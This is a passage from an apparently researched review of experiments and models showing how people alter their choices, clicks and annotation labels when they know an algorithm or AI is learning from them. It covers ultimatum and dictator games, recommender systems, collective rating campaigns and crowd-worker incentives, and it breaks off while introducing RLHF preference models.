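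Treiman and colleagues counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair. The training group rejected more unfair offers than the controls did (p = .01) but accepted fair offers about as often (p = .58). These two effects differed significantly (F(1,211) = 8.97, p = .003), so the training group wasn't simply rejecting more offers of both kinds.

These people may have given up money to earn more later, since they expected to face the AI they had trained. In a second experiment, 127 people trained an AI they expected to face, 107 trained one they knew only other participants would face, and 101 were controls. The table shows how many standard deviations each training group's acceptance rate fell below that of the controls. The paper presents acceptance rates only in charts, so these figures are estimates from its test statistics and group sizes.

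| Training group | Drop for unfair offers | Drop for fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would meet the AI | 0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Second experiment, would meet the AI | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, only others would meet it | 0.69 | 0.29 |

People training the AI for strangers were about as strict as those training it for themselves (p = .69 for unfair offers), although a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations would fit the data. The drop in acceptance of fair offers came mostly from offers of $4, which the controls accepted more often than either training group. Some people apparently didn't think $4 out of $10 was fair enough to teach an AI.

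Players who were strict about low offers on behalf of strangers may not have been purely altruistic. Everyone had heard about a later session, and Treiman and colleagues point out that players may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return. The researchers suggest running the experiment without a later session to remove any chance of a returned favor.

### What the rejections cost

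At the end, the researchers drew one of the 24 rounds at random and paid the player a bonus of 5 percent of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost the player 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn.

If each amount came up equally often, a player who accepted everything could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents, and one who rejected every unfair offer could expect 12.5 cents. Both also earned about 85 cents for the six minutes the game took. Rejecting every unfair offer therefore cost a player an expected 5 cents. Teaching the AI cost less than that, because the controls rejected some unfair offers too.

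The bonus rate was due to rise to 15 percent in the later session. If that session also paid for one round, a 34-cent increase in the AI's average offer would have been enough to make up for the 5 cents players gave up. Self-interest could therefore explain the first experiment, but it could not explain why people who would never meet the AI were strict.

Players also treated the AI's offers the same way as offers from other people. When a person rejects an AI's offer, no human proposer loses money, so a wish to hurt a greedy person can't be the whole motive. Most earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers from computers than from humans. This study may have found no difference because it showed the human partner as an anonymous silhouette, which probably provoked less anger than an actor sitting across the table.

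### The webcam on the screen

The training groups saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round, and the controls saw neither. People may have played more strictly because they felt observed, or because they guessed from the reminder what the researchers hoped to see. Comparing the two training groups doesn't rule out either explanation, since both saw the picture. The abstracts of the team's 2024 and 2025 papers don't mention a group that saw a camera without training an AI.

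Other evidence suggests that a camera alone does little in this game. *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* compared ultimatum game players with and without an eye tracker. Responders in both groups accepted offers at the same rate (p = 1.00), and proposers offered about as much (p = .49). Players' guesses about what the researchers wanted are harder to rule out as an explanation. The weak hints that de Quidt and colleagues tested shifted behavior too little to explain the second experiment, but a reminder in all 24 rounds may be stronger.

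The missing group could see the same icon with a caption such as "Offer recorded" and be told at the start that no AI would train on their answers.

### After the training has ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Across the experiments, people changed their answers to train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly.

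Treiman and colleagues then invited people back to play again and told them their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept up the changed behavior, and the researchers conclude that it had become a habit.

If people had rejected low offers only to teach the AI, they should have stopped once nothing was learning from them. Any wish to impress an observer should also have faded, as it did on the transplant wards. Habit could explain why they continued, but so could a change of opinion. After rejecting $3 several times, a player may have come to see it as an insulting offer. The people who came back may also have differed from those who didn't. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if the strictest trainers are also the most eager to return.

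A designer can't recover people's ordinary behavior just by announcing that training is over. If people keep a habit they formed while teaching the AI, the designer has to record their ordinary behavior before the teaching starts.

### Whether people think it through

Kool also suggested that people may not be thinking about the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out." Someone who already feels like rejecting a bad offer may take the news that an AI is learning as a reason to do it.

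Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this in three experiments by training the AI as a responder instead. In a later session, it would answer proposals from the player or from other participants. This reversed the financial incentive. Suppose a player is offered $2 out of $10. If the player accepts, the AI learns to accept $2, so the player can later offer it $2 and keep $8. If the player rejects the offer, the AI may learn to hold out for $4, which would leave the player with $6. Rejecting therefore loses the player $2 now and could lose them another $2 later, before the researchers convert the amounts into a bonus.

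People rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition, guided by social norms, than on deliberation aimed at personal gain. The result is evidence against the idea that people carefully steer the AI for profit. But someone who thought hard and wanted AIs to refuse unfair deals would also reject a $2 offer, so the choices don't show whether people reacted quickly or acted on a considered principle.

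### Dictators who train an algorithm

People can make an AI fairer in an ultimatum game by rejecting unfair offers. In a dictator game, the person who trains the AI decides the split alone, so they can only teach it fairness by giving money away.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an experiment with 322 students from Goethe University Frankfurt, grouped into 161 pairs of a dictator and a receiver. Both earned points by doing the same tedious search tasks. The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of splitting the points. One option, which the researchers called selfish, always gave the dictator at least as many points as the other option.

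The researchers used these 30 choices to train a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The algorithm then made a 31st choice on the dictator's behalf. The researchers paid out the 31st choice and one of the first 30, drawn at random, so the algorithm's single decision counted for as much money as all of the dictator's own choices together.

The five versions of the experiment differed in whom the training affected. The last column covers only choices where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

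| Version | What the algorithm's choices affected | Dictators | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The dictator's own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Externality | Also a future pair | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Offspring | Also a future pair, with the dictator receiving half of what the algorithm gave the future dictator | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
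| Offspring Switch | As in Offspring, but with a 50% chance of receiving half of the future receiver's amount instead | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Switch | The dictator's own pair, with a 50% chance that the two swapped payments from the 31st choice | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Knowing that their choices would also affect a future pair didn't make dictators less selfish (p = .85), and neither did a share in the future dictator's earnings (the Offspring treatment). Dictators were less selfish when they might instead get the future receiver's share (Offspring Switch), and so could lose money because of what they had taught the AI. The proportion of selfish choices fell from 73.0 percent in Offspring to 58.7 percent in Offspring Switch (p < .001).

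Self-interest explains part of this drop. In Offspring Switch, the receiver's payment made up 10 percent of what a dictator could expect to earn, so even a dictator who cared only about money should have chosen the selfish option in just 80 percent of rounds. In Switch, the receiver's payment made up 25 percent, and such a dictator should have chosen the selfish option in 70 percent of rounds. If dictators had cared only about money, they should have been more selfish in Offspring Switch than in Switch, but they were less selfish.

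Klockmann and colleagues interpret this as a sense of responsibility toward the future pair, which people feel only when they don't know which position they will occupy. They compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The difference between Offspring Switch and Switch was not significant across all choices (p = .081). It was significant for choices with a conflict of interest (p = .039), but only at the 10 percent level after one correction for the number of comparisons. The large difference between Offspring and Offspring Switch remained significant after the corrections.

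Dictators also took longer to choose in Offspring Switch (13.9 seconds on average) than in Offspring (9.9 seconds). Both figures include a compulsory three-second wait. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that people deliberate about what they are teaching an algorithm when what it learns might hurt them.

### One trainer among a hundred

In these experiments, each dictator alone trained the algorithm for the current pair. Real systems usually learn from many people, so each person's data matter less. *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025) reports that this lower pivotality (the extent to which one person's choices decide the outcome) makes people more selfish.

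*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment, which used the same 30 choices and the same kind of algorithm. The baseline group is the same 34 dictators as above, who supplied all of the training data and chose selfishly 70.3 percent of the time. Another 34 dictators each supplied half of the data, with the other half coming from a dictator in an earlier session, and chose selfishly 77.3 percent of the time (p = .045). A further 29 each supplied only 1 percent, with the rest coming from 99 earlier dictators, and chose selfishly 79.2 percent of the time (p = .025). When the two players' interests conflicted, 66 percent of choices were selfish in the baseline group, compared with 80 percent in each of the other two groups.

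Dictators who supply only 1 percent of the data may take more for themselves in the first 30 rounds to make up for having little effect on what they earn from the algorithm. To test this, the researchers had 30 dictators train an algorithm that decided only for another pair, while someone else's data determined their own payment. These dictators had no financial stake in the training but were fully responsible for the result. They made 70.9 percent selfish choices, almost the same as the baseline. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that the groups whose data was diluted became more selfish because they felt less responsible.

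The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small. Reducing a person's share of the data to 1 percent raised selfish choices by 9 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 16. Sharing the data with one other person seems to have had nearly as large an effect as sharing it with 99, although the dictators who shared with one person also affected that person's pair. If a single partner is enough to weaken people's sense of responsibility, almost any real dataset will weaken it too.

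It is also unclear which group behaved normally. Klockmann and colleagues think a large dataset gives people an excuse to be selfish. But people who train an algorithm alone might be unusually generous, while those who supply a small part of the data behave as they usually do. One detail favors this second possibility. When the receiver was better off, the estimated weight that dictators put on the receiver's payment was slightly positive for those who trained the algorithm alone, which the paper describes as unusual, and slightly negative for those who supplied 1 percent of the data. Only a comparison with people who faced the same choices with no algorithm could settle the question. If the second possibility is right, data from many people is a better guide to ordinary behavior than data from one person.

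Some people try to teach an AI even when it is also learning from many others. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with many people on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Why responders punish and dictators keep the money

The two teams seem to disagree about whether people will make sacrifices to improve an AI that serves strangers. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who didn't. Klockmann and colleagues' dictators all knew they were training an algorithm, so if this knowledge made them more generous, it did so in every group, including the baseline.

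The two experiments had similar results where their designs overlap, and neither shows that people hold an AI for strangers to a different standard than an AI for themselves. Responders were about as strict when training an AI for others as when training one for themselves, and dictators were about as selfish in both cases.

The experiments also differed in how much money players gave up to be fair. A responder who rejected every unfair offer could expect to lose 5 cents. Students in the intergenerational experiment took home €13.17 on average, so a generous choice could cost a dictator euros instead of cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and that their participants might have put their own earnings first if they had more to lose.

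Another difference is who benefits from the training. A responder who trains a proposer to be fair helps future responders, while a dictator who trains an algorithm to be generous takes money from future dictators. People who side with others in their own position would therefore reject unfair offers as responders but be selfish as dictators. They would become more generous if the positions might be swapped, as dictators did in Offspring Switch.

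The 2025 ultimatum experiments don't fit this explanation. Some of those players would later make proposals to the AI they had trained, so siding with their own future position would have meant accepting low offers. The urge to punish explains their behavior better. A responder who is offered $2 out of $10 can feel justified in rejecting it, whatever the AI learns from that. Knowing that an algorithm is learning can strengthen this urge in a responder but not in a dictator, who has no grievance to act on.

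How much influence players think they have may also matter. Responders in the training groups read that their answers would train the AI, and nothing suggested that those answers would be only a small part of the data. If responsibility works in the ultimatum game as it seems to in the dictator game, responders who knew they supplied only 1 percent of the data should reject fewer low offers. If responders mainly want to punish a bad offer, their share of the data should make little difference.

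### What a model would infer

A literal learner would take a rejected offer as evidence of what the player wants in general. Klockmann and colleagues describe a player's preferences with a formula that such a learner could use:

value = (1 − w) · own payment + w · other player's payment

Here w is the weight the player puts on the other player's payment. It can depend on which player gets more, and a negative w means the player dislikes the other's gain. A rejection is worth 0 because neither player gets anything.

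Suppose a responder who would normally accept $2 out of $10 rejects it while training an AI, but still accepts $3. If w is the weight the responder puts on the other player's money and 1 − w the weight on their own, accepting $2 is worth 2(1 − w) + 8w, or 2 + 6w. This is below 0, the value of rejecting, only if w is less than about −0.33. Accepting $3 is worth 3 + 4w, which is above 0 if w is greater than −0.75. The learner would therefore estimate w to be between −0.75 and −0.33.

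At w = −0.5, the formula implies that this person would pay $1 to make a richer person lose anything over $3. A model that applied this estimate to everyday life would predict that people sabotage their better-off neighbors. But the responder may only have wanted the AI to make better offers. Even when the responder isn't trying to teach an AI, the formula leaves out that people punish a proposer for choosing an unfair split, which is different from resenting someone for having more.

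An AI that learns only which offers succeed would make a milder mistake. Suppose responders normally accept $3 in 85 percent of cases and $4 in 95 percent. An AI that maximizes its earnings would offer $3, because that earns it $5.95 on average, compared with $5.70 for offering $4. If responders who know they are training it accept $3 only 60 percent of the time, that offer earns just $4.20, and the AI learns to offer $4. When later used with people who behave normally, it would earn an average of 25 cents less per game than if it offered $3. It would underestimate how often those people accept $3, but the responders who trained it would have got the fairer offer they wanted.

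The usual checks might not reveal the error. Klockmann and colleagues trained their algorithm on 24 of each dictator's choices in the intergenerational experiment and had it predict the other six. It was right 78 to 84 percent of the time in all five versions, although dictators were much more generous in some than in others. Dictators in every version also thought the algorithm's decision matched their preferences well, rating the match 4.3 out of 5 on average. A developer who saw only these figures would have no reason to suspect that the training had changed people's choices, because the test choices also came from people who knew an algorithm was learning from them. To detect the change, the developer would need choices people made before they knew about the algorithm.

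## Users who click to shape their future recommendations

A music service has few records of choices people made before they knew about its algorithm, because most of its customers already know that it learns from what they play. It also has a hard time telling strategic choices from those that reflect taste, because its algorithm chooses the songs. Cen and colleagues built their own music player to separate the two.

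### A music player with random songs

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analyzed the clicks of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump around within it. The player drew its songs at random from a bank of 196 hits, regardless of what the person had clicked, so the music couldn't be the reason if one group clicked differently from another.

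At the start, half of the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that it would learn what music people in general like. Both groups knew that researchers were recording and learning from their clicks, but only the first group expected recommendations, so an observer effect doesn't explain a difference between them.

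In the first session, everyone was supposed to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, some people read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to dwell time, the time they spent on each song. The rest read nothing new. Naive users, who only do what they enjoy at the moment, should click the same way in every group.

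The table shows how many more or fewer clicks people made on average in the second session.

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes count more, compared with no new information | +2.9 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Dwell time counts more, compared with no new information | −3.0 | Not significant | Not significant |
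| Expected recommendations, compared with did not | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

People who read that likes counted more rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that dwell time counted more. People who expected recommendations also spent roughly a fifth to a quarter less time on each song. There is weak evidence (p = .06) that listening times varied more from song to song in the dwell-time group, as if people were lingering on favorites and leaving the rest quickly.

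Some of this could be a demand effect, since a person who reads that likes matter may think the researchers want more of them. Cen and colleagues reply that people in the dwell-time group cut back on likes, which their instructions never mentioned. This only partly answers the objection, because "dwell time counts more" implies that likes count less. The comparison based on expected recommendations is stronger evidence, since neither group was told which clicks the researchers cared about. The effect was also larger among people who used music services often and so had more use for good recommendations. They made 4.7 more ratings if they expected recommendations, while infrequent users made 1.5 more (p = .03 for the difference).

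However, people who expected recommendations rated more songs largely because they got through more of them. When the researchers counted ratings per song, the difference was no longer significant, while the effects of the information about likes and dwell time remained clear. Sampling songs quickly is a sensible way to train an algorithm, but the two descriptions also gave people different ideas of the task. Those who thought they were helping to find out what the public likes may have felt obliged to listen to each song properly.

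### What people report about real platforms

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 percent of the answers as a clear yes, 28 percent as a no, and 25 percent as unclear. The 47 percent figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the sessions.

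Some people described opening links from friends in private browsing or separate accounts. Others described leaving a playlist running for a day or two to get recommendations for similar songs. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they like the band and wanted more punk.

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed 100 American TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023). About 60 percent said they do things to shape their feed, and about 30 percent said they would watch different videos if TikTok offered a private mode that recorded nothing. Some would watch videos they now avoid, and others would watch videos they enjoy but don't want to fill their feed. One respondent follows no hikers so that "tiktok doesn't know i have an interest in it."

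People's beliefs about how the algorithm works also affect what they click. When Haupt and colleagues asked what respondents would watch to get more sports videos, most chose videos about beard-cutting or weight loss. More than half based such choices on whether content is traditionally considered to be for men or for women. A recommender that groups videos differently could infer the wrong interests from these choices.

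*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) found in a May 2025 survey that 68 of 100 Americans had deliberately interacted with something to get more of it, and 62 had avoided something to get less. All three surveys rely on self-reports and count someone who has done this once the same as someone who does it every day. Their results are therefore compatible with *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a research review that expects users mostly to pick whatever they like best at the moment. People may choose that way for most of their clicks and still act strategically when they notice something they don't want more of.

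### Skipping a song to get a better playlist

Haupt and colleagues explain such choices with a signaling game, in which one player acts partly to tell another something about themselves. It has three phases:

1. The platform commits to a rule that turns a record of what someone watched or played into a recommendation. Users know the rule.
2. New users see a random mix of content, and the platform records what they consume. Consuming something they like is worth 1 point to them, consuming something they dislike is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0.
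3. The platform applies its rule, and users enjoy the recommendations or put up with them.

Haupt and colleagues model a platform that has the same goal as its users, so any distortion comes from how the platform learns rather than from a conflict of interest. They prove that some users will have a reason to distort their choices if the platform assumes those choices reflect true preferences, it serves different content to different people, and future recommendations matter enough.

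Suppose 70 percent of a music service's new listeners are pop fans and 30 percent are jazz fans. Pop fans like 95 percent of hit songs and jazz fans like 60 percent. The service plays each new listener one hit, then either ten pop songs or ten jazz songs. On average, a jazz fan will like nine songs if they are jazz and six if they are pop. A pop fan will like an average of 9.5 songs if they are pop and two if they are jazz.

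A literal recommender assumes people finish the songs they like and skip the rest. If a newcomer finishes the hit, the probability that they are a pop fan is (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 79 percent, so the service plays pop. If they skip it, the probability that they are a jazz fan is (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 77 percent, so it plays jazz. The table shows the combined value of the hit and the next ten songs, assuming that listeners skip any of those ten they dislike.

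| Listener | Finishes the hit | Skips the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz fan who likes the hit | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Pop fan who dislikes the hit | −1 + 9.5 = 8.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The jazz fan skips a hit they like, giving up 1 point now for 3 points later. If only three songs followed instead of ten, the jazz playlist would add 0.9 points, so the jazz fan would finish the hit. The pop fan sits through a song they dislike so that the service won't classify them as a jazz fan.

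These distortions help the service choose playlists. If everyone behaved naturally, it would choose correctly for 95 percent of pop fans but only 40 percent of jazz fans. When listeners act strategically, every pop fan finishes the hit and every jazz fan skips it, so the service always chooses correctly.

But once the later songs have confirmed who the jazz fans are, a literal recommender will also wrongly infer that they like none of the hits, because they skip every one. They actually like 60 percent of them. A recommender that accounted for the strategy would treat a skip as a sign that the listener is a jazz fan, and wouldn't infer from it whether they liked the song.

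Haupt and colleagues' own example has a majority, a minority and mainstream content that both groups enjoy. (Their formula makes the minority more than half of all users, so the example's logic is useful but its numbers are not.) Minority users skip the mainstream content and consume everything aimed at their own group, even items they dislike, which makes them look more stereotypical than they are. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of a group would do at least as well if the others in it stopped distorting their choices. In the music example, once all other jazz fans skip every hit, the service raises the probability that anyone who finishes one is a pop fan from 79 to 100 percent, which makes a jazz fan who knows nothing about the algorithm harder to recognize.

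The researchers suggest three remedies. A platform can assume that the minority is larger than its data suggest, though it will then misjudge more of the majority. It can promise not to learn from how people respond to mainstream content. In the music example, jazz fans could then listen to the hits they like, but the service would lose its only evidence about who they are. Or the platform can change what newcomers see first. A jazz standard that most jazz fans like and most pop fans dislike would identify listeners without requiring many of them to skip a song they enjoy.

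Haupt and colleagues also think platforms can take likes and follows at face value, because people can press a button without giving up a song they want to hear. But this also makes the buttons easy to misuse. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to the Blink-182 song they hated didn't have to sit through it, and in the music experiment, people changed how often they pressed such buttons when they had new information about the algorithm.

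### When the data mislead

Strategic users can also make up for a recommender's crude categories. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe a film service that sorts viewers into only three categories: those who watch horror, comedy, or both. A horror fan who clicks on a few favorite comedies ends up in the third category, and half of their recommendations are then comedies.

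Suppose the service has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and this viewer likes 80 of the horror films and 20 of the comedies. If they click on everything they like, they get an even mix and enjoy 50 of every 100 recommendations. If they never click on a comedy, the service shows them horror 99 percent of the time, and they enjoy about 79. The service earns money from clicks, so it benefits too, getting about 79 clicks instead of 50. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting, strategic behavior never lowers the service's payoff as long as the algorithm stays the same. More generally, it can help a service whose goals are sufficiently similar to its users' goals.

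This behavior causes problems when the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose the platform wants to show fewer violent films and considers giving everyone an even mix of horror and comedy. In its records, this viewer clicks on 80 percent of horror films and no comedies, so the platform predicts 40 clicks per 100 recommendations. But once everyone gets the same mix, the viewer has no reason to avoid comedies and will click on 50 of the 100. If the platform instead builds a better recommender that can learn people's taste in individual films, the old data won't help it find the 20 comedies the viewer likes, because the viewer never clicked on them.

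Cen and colleagues also show that giving the platform a richer set of user models can lower its payoff when users are strategic. These problems do not arise when users are naive.

The usual way to compare two algorithms is to give each to a random group of users and see which gets more clicks. In their paper on the music experiment, Cen and colleagues point out that this can favor the worse one. People may press "like" more often under a new algorithm because its suggestions are poor and they are trying to correct them. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the new algorithm caused the extra clicks, but not that people enjoyed what they clicked on.

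A platform might instead switch to a signal that people don't think about, such as how fast they scroll. Cen and colleagues argue that this works only until users find out and trust the platform less. They recommend designing algorithms that give people no reason to act strategically, for example by letting them choose among several algorithms or tell the platform directly what they want. The horror fan could then click on a comedy without worrying about tomorrow's feed. But people would have to believe that the controls work. The paper also supports its proposal with a model, not a test on users.

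### Users who act together

A recommender also uses one person's clicks to decide what to show others. In Fedorova and colleagues' survey, 57 of 100 people believed that their interactions affected other people's recommendations, and 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided something for that reason. Most of those who had interacted wanted to promote people or causes they supported. One liked, shared and saved a woman's fundraising video on TikTok so that more people would see it. Others ignored sensational or harmful posts to avoid spreading them.

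One person can't do much this way, but groups have organized on TikTok to promote Black creators and books by marginalized authors. Fedorova and colleagues model when such campaigns work. Their recommender takes a table of users' ratings and keeps only the strongest patterns of taste. If a group of readers likes a single book that nobody else rates, the strength of that pattern is the rating times the square root of the number of readers.

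Suppose there are 100 popular books. Each has 50 fans who rate it 5 and like nothing else, which gives the book a strength of 5 × √50, or about 35. A niche book has 16 such fans, for a strength of 20. If the recommender discards every book with a strength below 30, it will recommend popular books to those 16 readers, who don't like any of them.

Now one fan of each popular book joins a campaign and gives the niche book a rating of 3. Fedorova and colleagues' formula guarantees that the niche pattern and all the popular ones will have a strength of at least

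√(min(5² × 50, 3² × 100 + 5² × 16) − 3 × √100 × 5) = √(1,250 − 150) ≈ 33

The minimum is between the weakest popular pattern and the niche book's ratings after the campaign. The subtracted term accounts for overlap with the campaigners' other tastes, and its last factor, 5, is the total rating that the campaigners give to any one popular book. Since 33 is above 30, the recommender keeps the niche pattern and recommends the book to the 16 readers who want it. The campaigners still get their own favorites because they rated them higher than the niche book.

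The guarantee applies only if the campaigners' tastes vary enough. With 100 popular books, their ratings of the niche book must add up to more than ten times their total for any single popular book. Here the totals are 300 for the niche book and 5 for a popular one, but a hundred fans of the same bestseller would not come close to meeting this condition. Their campaign might still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

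The platform can benefit from such a campaign even if users see it as a protest. The campaign adds 300 points of engagement, which helps if the platform earns money from engagement, and 16 more readers get the right book, which helps if it wants accurate recommendations. The engagement figure counts a rating given out of solidarity the same as any other, which an advertiser might dispute.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with records from Goodreads, a website where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of about 85,000 users to pick two of four new young-adult books for each reader. They then changed the data to look as if 80 percent of readers of popular books had each listed one of ten niche books and an earlier book by one of the same authors. Before the change, the model picked the niche book for 47 of the 149 test readers who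 had listed one, and afterward it did so for 145. Its overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Real campaigns are unlikely to recruit four-fifths of mainstream readers, though the researchers expect smaller ones to work too. The test also counted only readers who wanted the niche books. So many simulated readers had listed these books that the model may have learned only that they were popular, not who would enjoy them. To find out, the researchers would have to test how often the model picks the books for readers who don't want them.

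## What annotators and chatbot users do when their ratings train a model

A listener who presses "like" in a music app hopes to hear better songs. A paid annotator may never use the model that learns from their labels, and may earn money only if the client accepts them. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers does use the product, but so do millions of others. These motives could lead each group to respond differently to knowing that a model learns from them. However, no published experiment seems to have compared raters who know their answers will train a model with raters who don't. The available studies mostly examine how answers depend on the question, pay, instructions and screen design.

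### Asking about a fact or about a rule

Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs, and a developer wants software that spots violations in photos. The developer could ask annotators whether each dog breaks the rule, or only whether it is large. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two questions produce different labels, even though the answers should match.

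The researchers wrote four codes of conduct, covering clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each code, 40 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled each of 2,000 images or short texts. Half of the workers never saw the code and said only whether each of the three features was present. If a worker ticked any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The other half read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

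The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 38 percent of individual meals, and for 63 percent of the meals that the feature group disagreed about.

A lack of context doesn't explain the gap. A third group answered the feature questions after reading what they were for, such as checking whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", and its answers still differed significantly from those of people who judged the rule. Asking about violations rather than compliance made no significant difference, and neither did having people judge the rule before or after the features.

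Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was broken, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a dog counts as large. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the annotator should tick "large". But if a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, they should report a violation only if the chance is above 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67 percent. The same annotator would call the dog large but say that it breaks no rule. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

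Careless answers could also contribute, because three questions give a worker three chances to tick a feature by mistake. A worker who wrongly ticks 5 percent of absent features would find a violation in 14 percent of harmless items. However, carelessness wouldn't explain why the two groups generally differed most on ambiguous items.

The researchers then trained standard image and text models on each set of labels and tested how well the models predicted people's verdicts on new items. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and flagged more items that people considered acceptable. Using the feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For forum comments, using labels from people who had judged the rule improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent from using a larger model.

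There is experimental evidence that people label the same item differently when their answer amounts to a verdict. By analogy, annotators might also become more lenient if they learned that a model would use their labels to judge other people. But responders in the ultimatum game became stricter when they knew that an AI was learning from them, which suggests the opposite.

### Answering as the client expects

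*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with crowd workers who tagged misogynistic tweets. Some said their values or empathy influenced their work, but for most, earning money by meeting the client's expectations mattered more than their own values. These are self-reports, but they bear on Lambert's open question about whose values annotators follow.

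Labels are commonly checked against the majority's answer, which gives annotators a reason to report the answer they expect from others instead of their own. Suppose a client pays 10 cents for each label that matches the majority and nothing for the rest. An annotator thinks a tweet is harmless but is 70 percent confident that the majority will call it hateful. Labeling it harmless earns them 3 cents on average, and labeling it hateful earns them 7. If they label it hateful, the label is a prediction of other people's answers. If the other annotators reason the same way, the majority view may also consist largely of predictions.

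*Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) proves that labels can become worthless when clients judge them only by whether annotators agree. If the annotators share a prejudice unrelated to the right answers, there is always an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own answers) where everyone reports the prejudice, including those who know better.

The paper gives the example of teaching assistants who grade different questions in an exam. Instead of working through a student's answer, an assistant can look at the student's grade for an earlier question and give a similar one. Suppose a professor has two assistants grade every answer and pays each of them $1 when their grades match, and the earlier grade is correct for 60 percent of answers. If one assistant always copies the earlier grade, the other earns $60 per 100 answers by grading carefully and $100 by copying too.

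The paper also finds that a few items with known answers are generally enough to break this equilibrium. The professor could secretly grade 5 of the 100 answers, pay nothing for matches on those, and deduct $25 for each wrong grade. An assistant who copies would get two of the five wrong on average and end up with $45, while one who grades carefully and correctly would keep $57.

Hidden checks work well if there is a right answer. Whether a tweet is hateful is partly a matter of opinion, so the "known" answer is often the client's opinion. The checks then stop annotators from copying one another but reward them for guessing what the client thinks. No study seems to have examined whether annotators try to spot these checks. If they can spot them, they may take care only over those items, much as hospital staff washed their hands more when an auditor was in sight.

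Some labels are biased simply because the annotator wants to finish sooner. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who reviewed labels suggested by an AI showed a weak tendency to underreport errors to save themselves work. Those with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for top performers made no meaningful difference. So when annotators agree with an AI, a developer can't assume that they believe its labels are correct or that they are trying to please anyone.

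Clients can also ask for personal opinions. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries chose between chatbot answers and were told to follow their own opinions, not an external rubric. They were paid a fixed rate of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. This removes the direct reward for matching the majority, though annotators who want to be hired again may still try to guess what the client would like.

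### Training annotators to fit the algorithm

Another option is to teach annotators to answer the way the algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle moves across a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. People watched pairs of short clips and said which path they preferred.

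Most algorithms assume that people compare clips by the total points earned in each. A less common assumption is that people compare them by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = best total from the start of the clip − (points earned in the clip + best total from its end)

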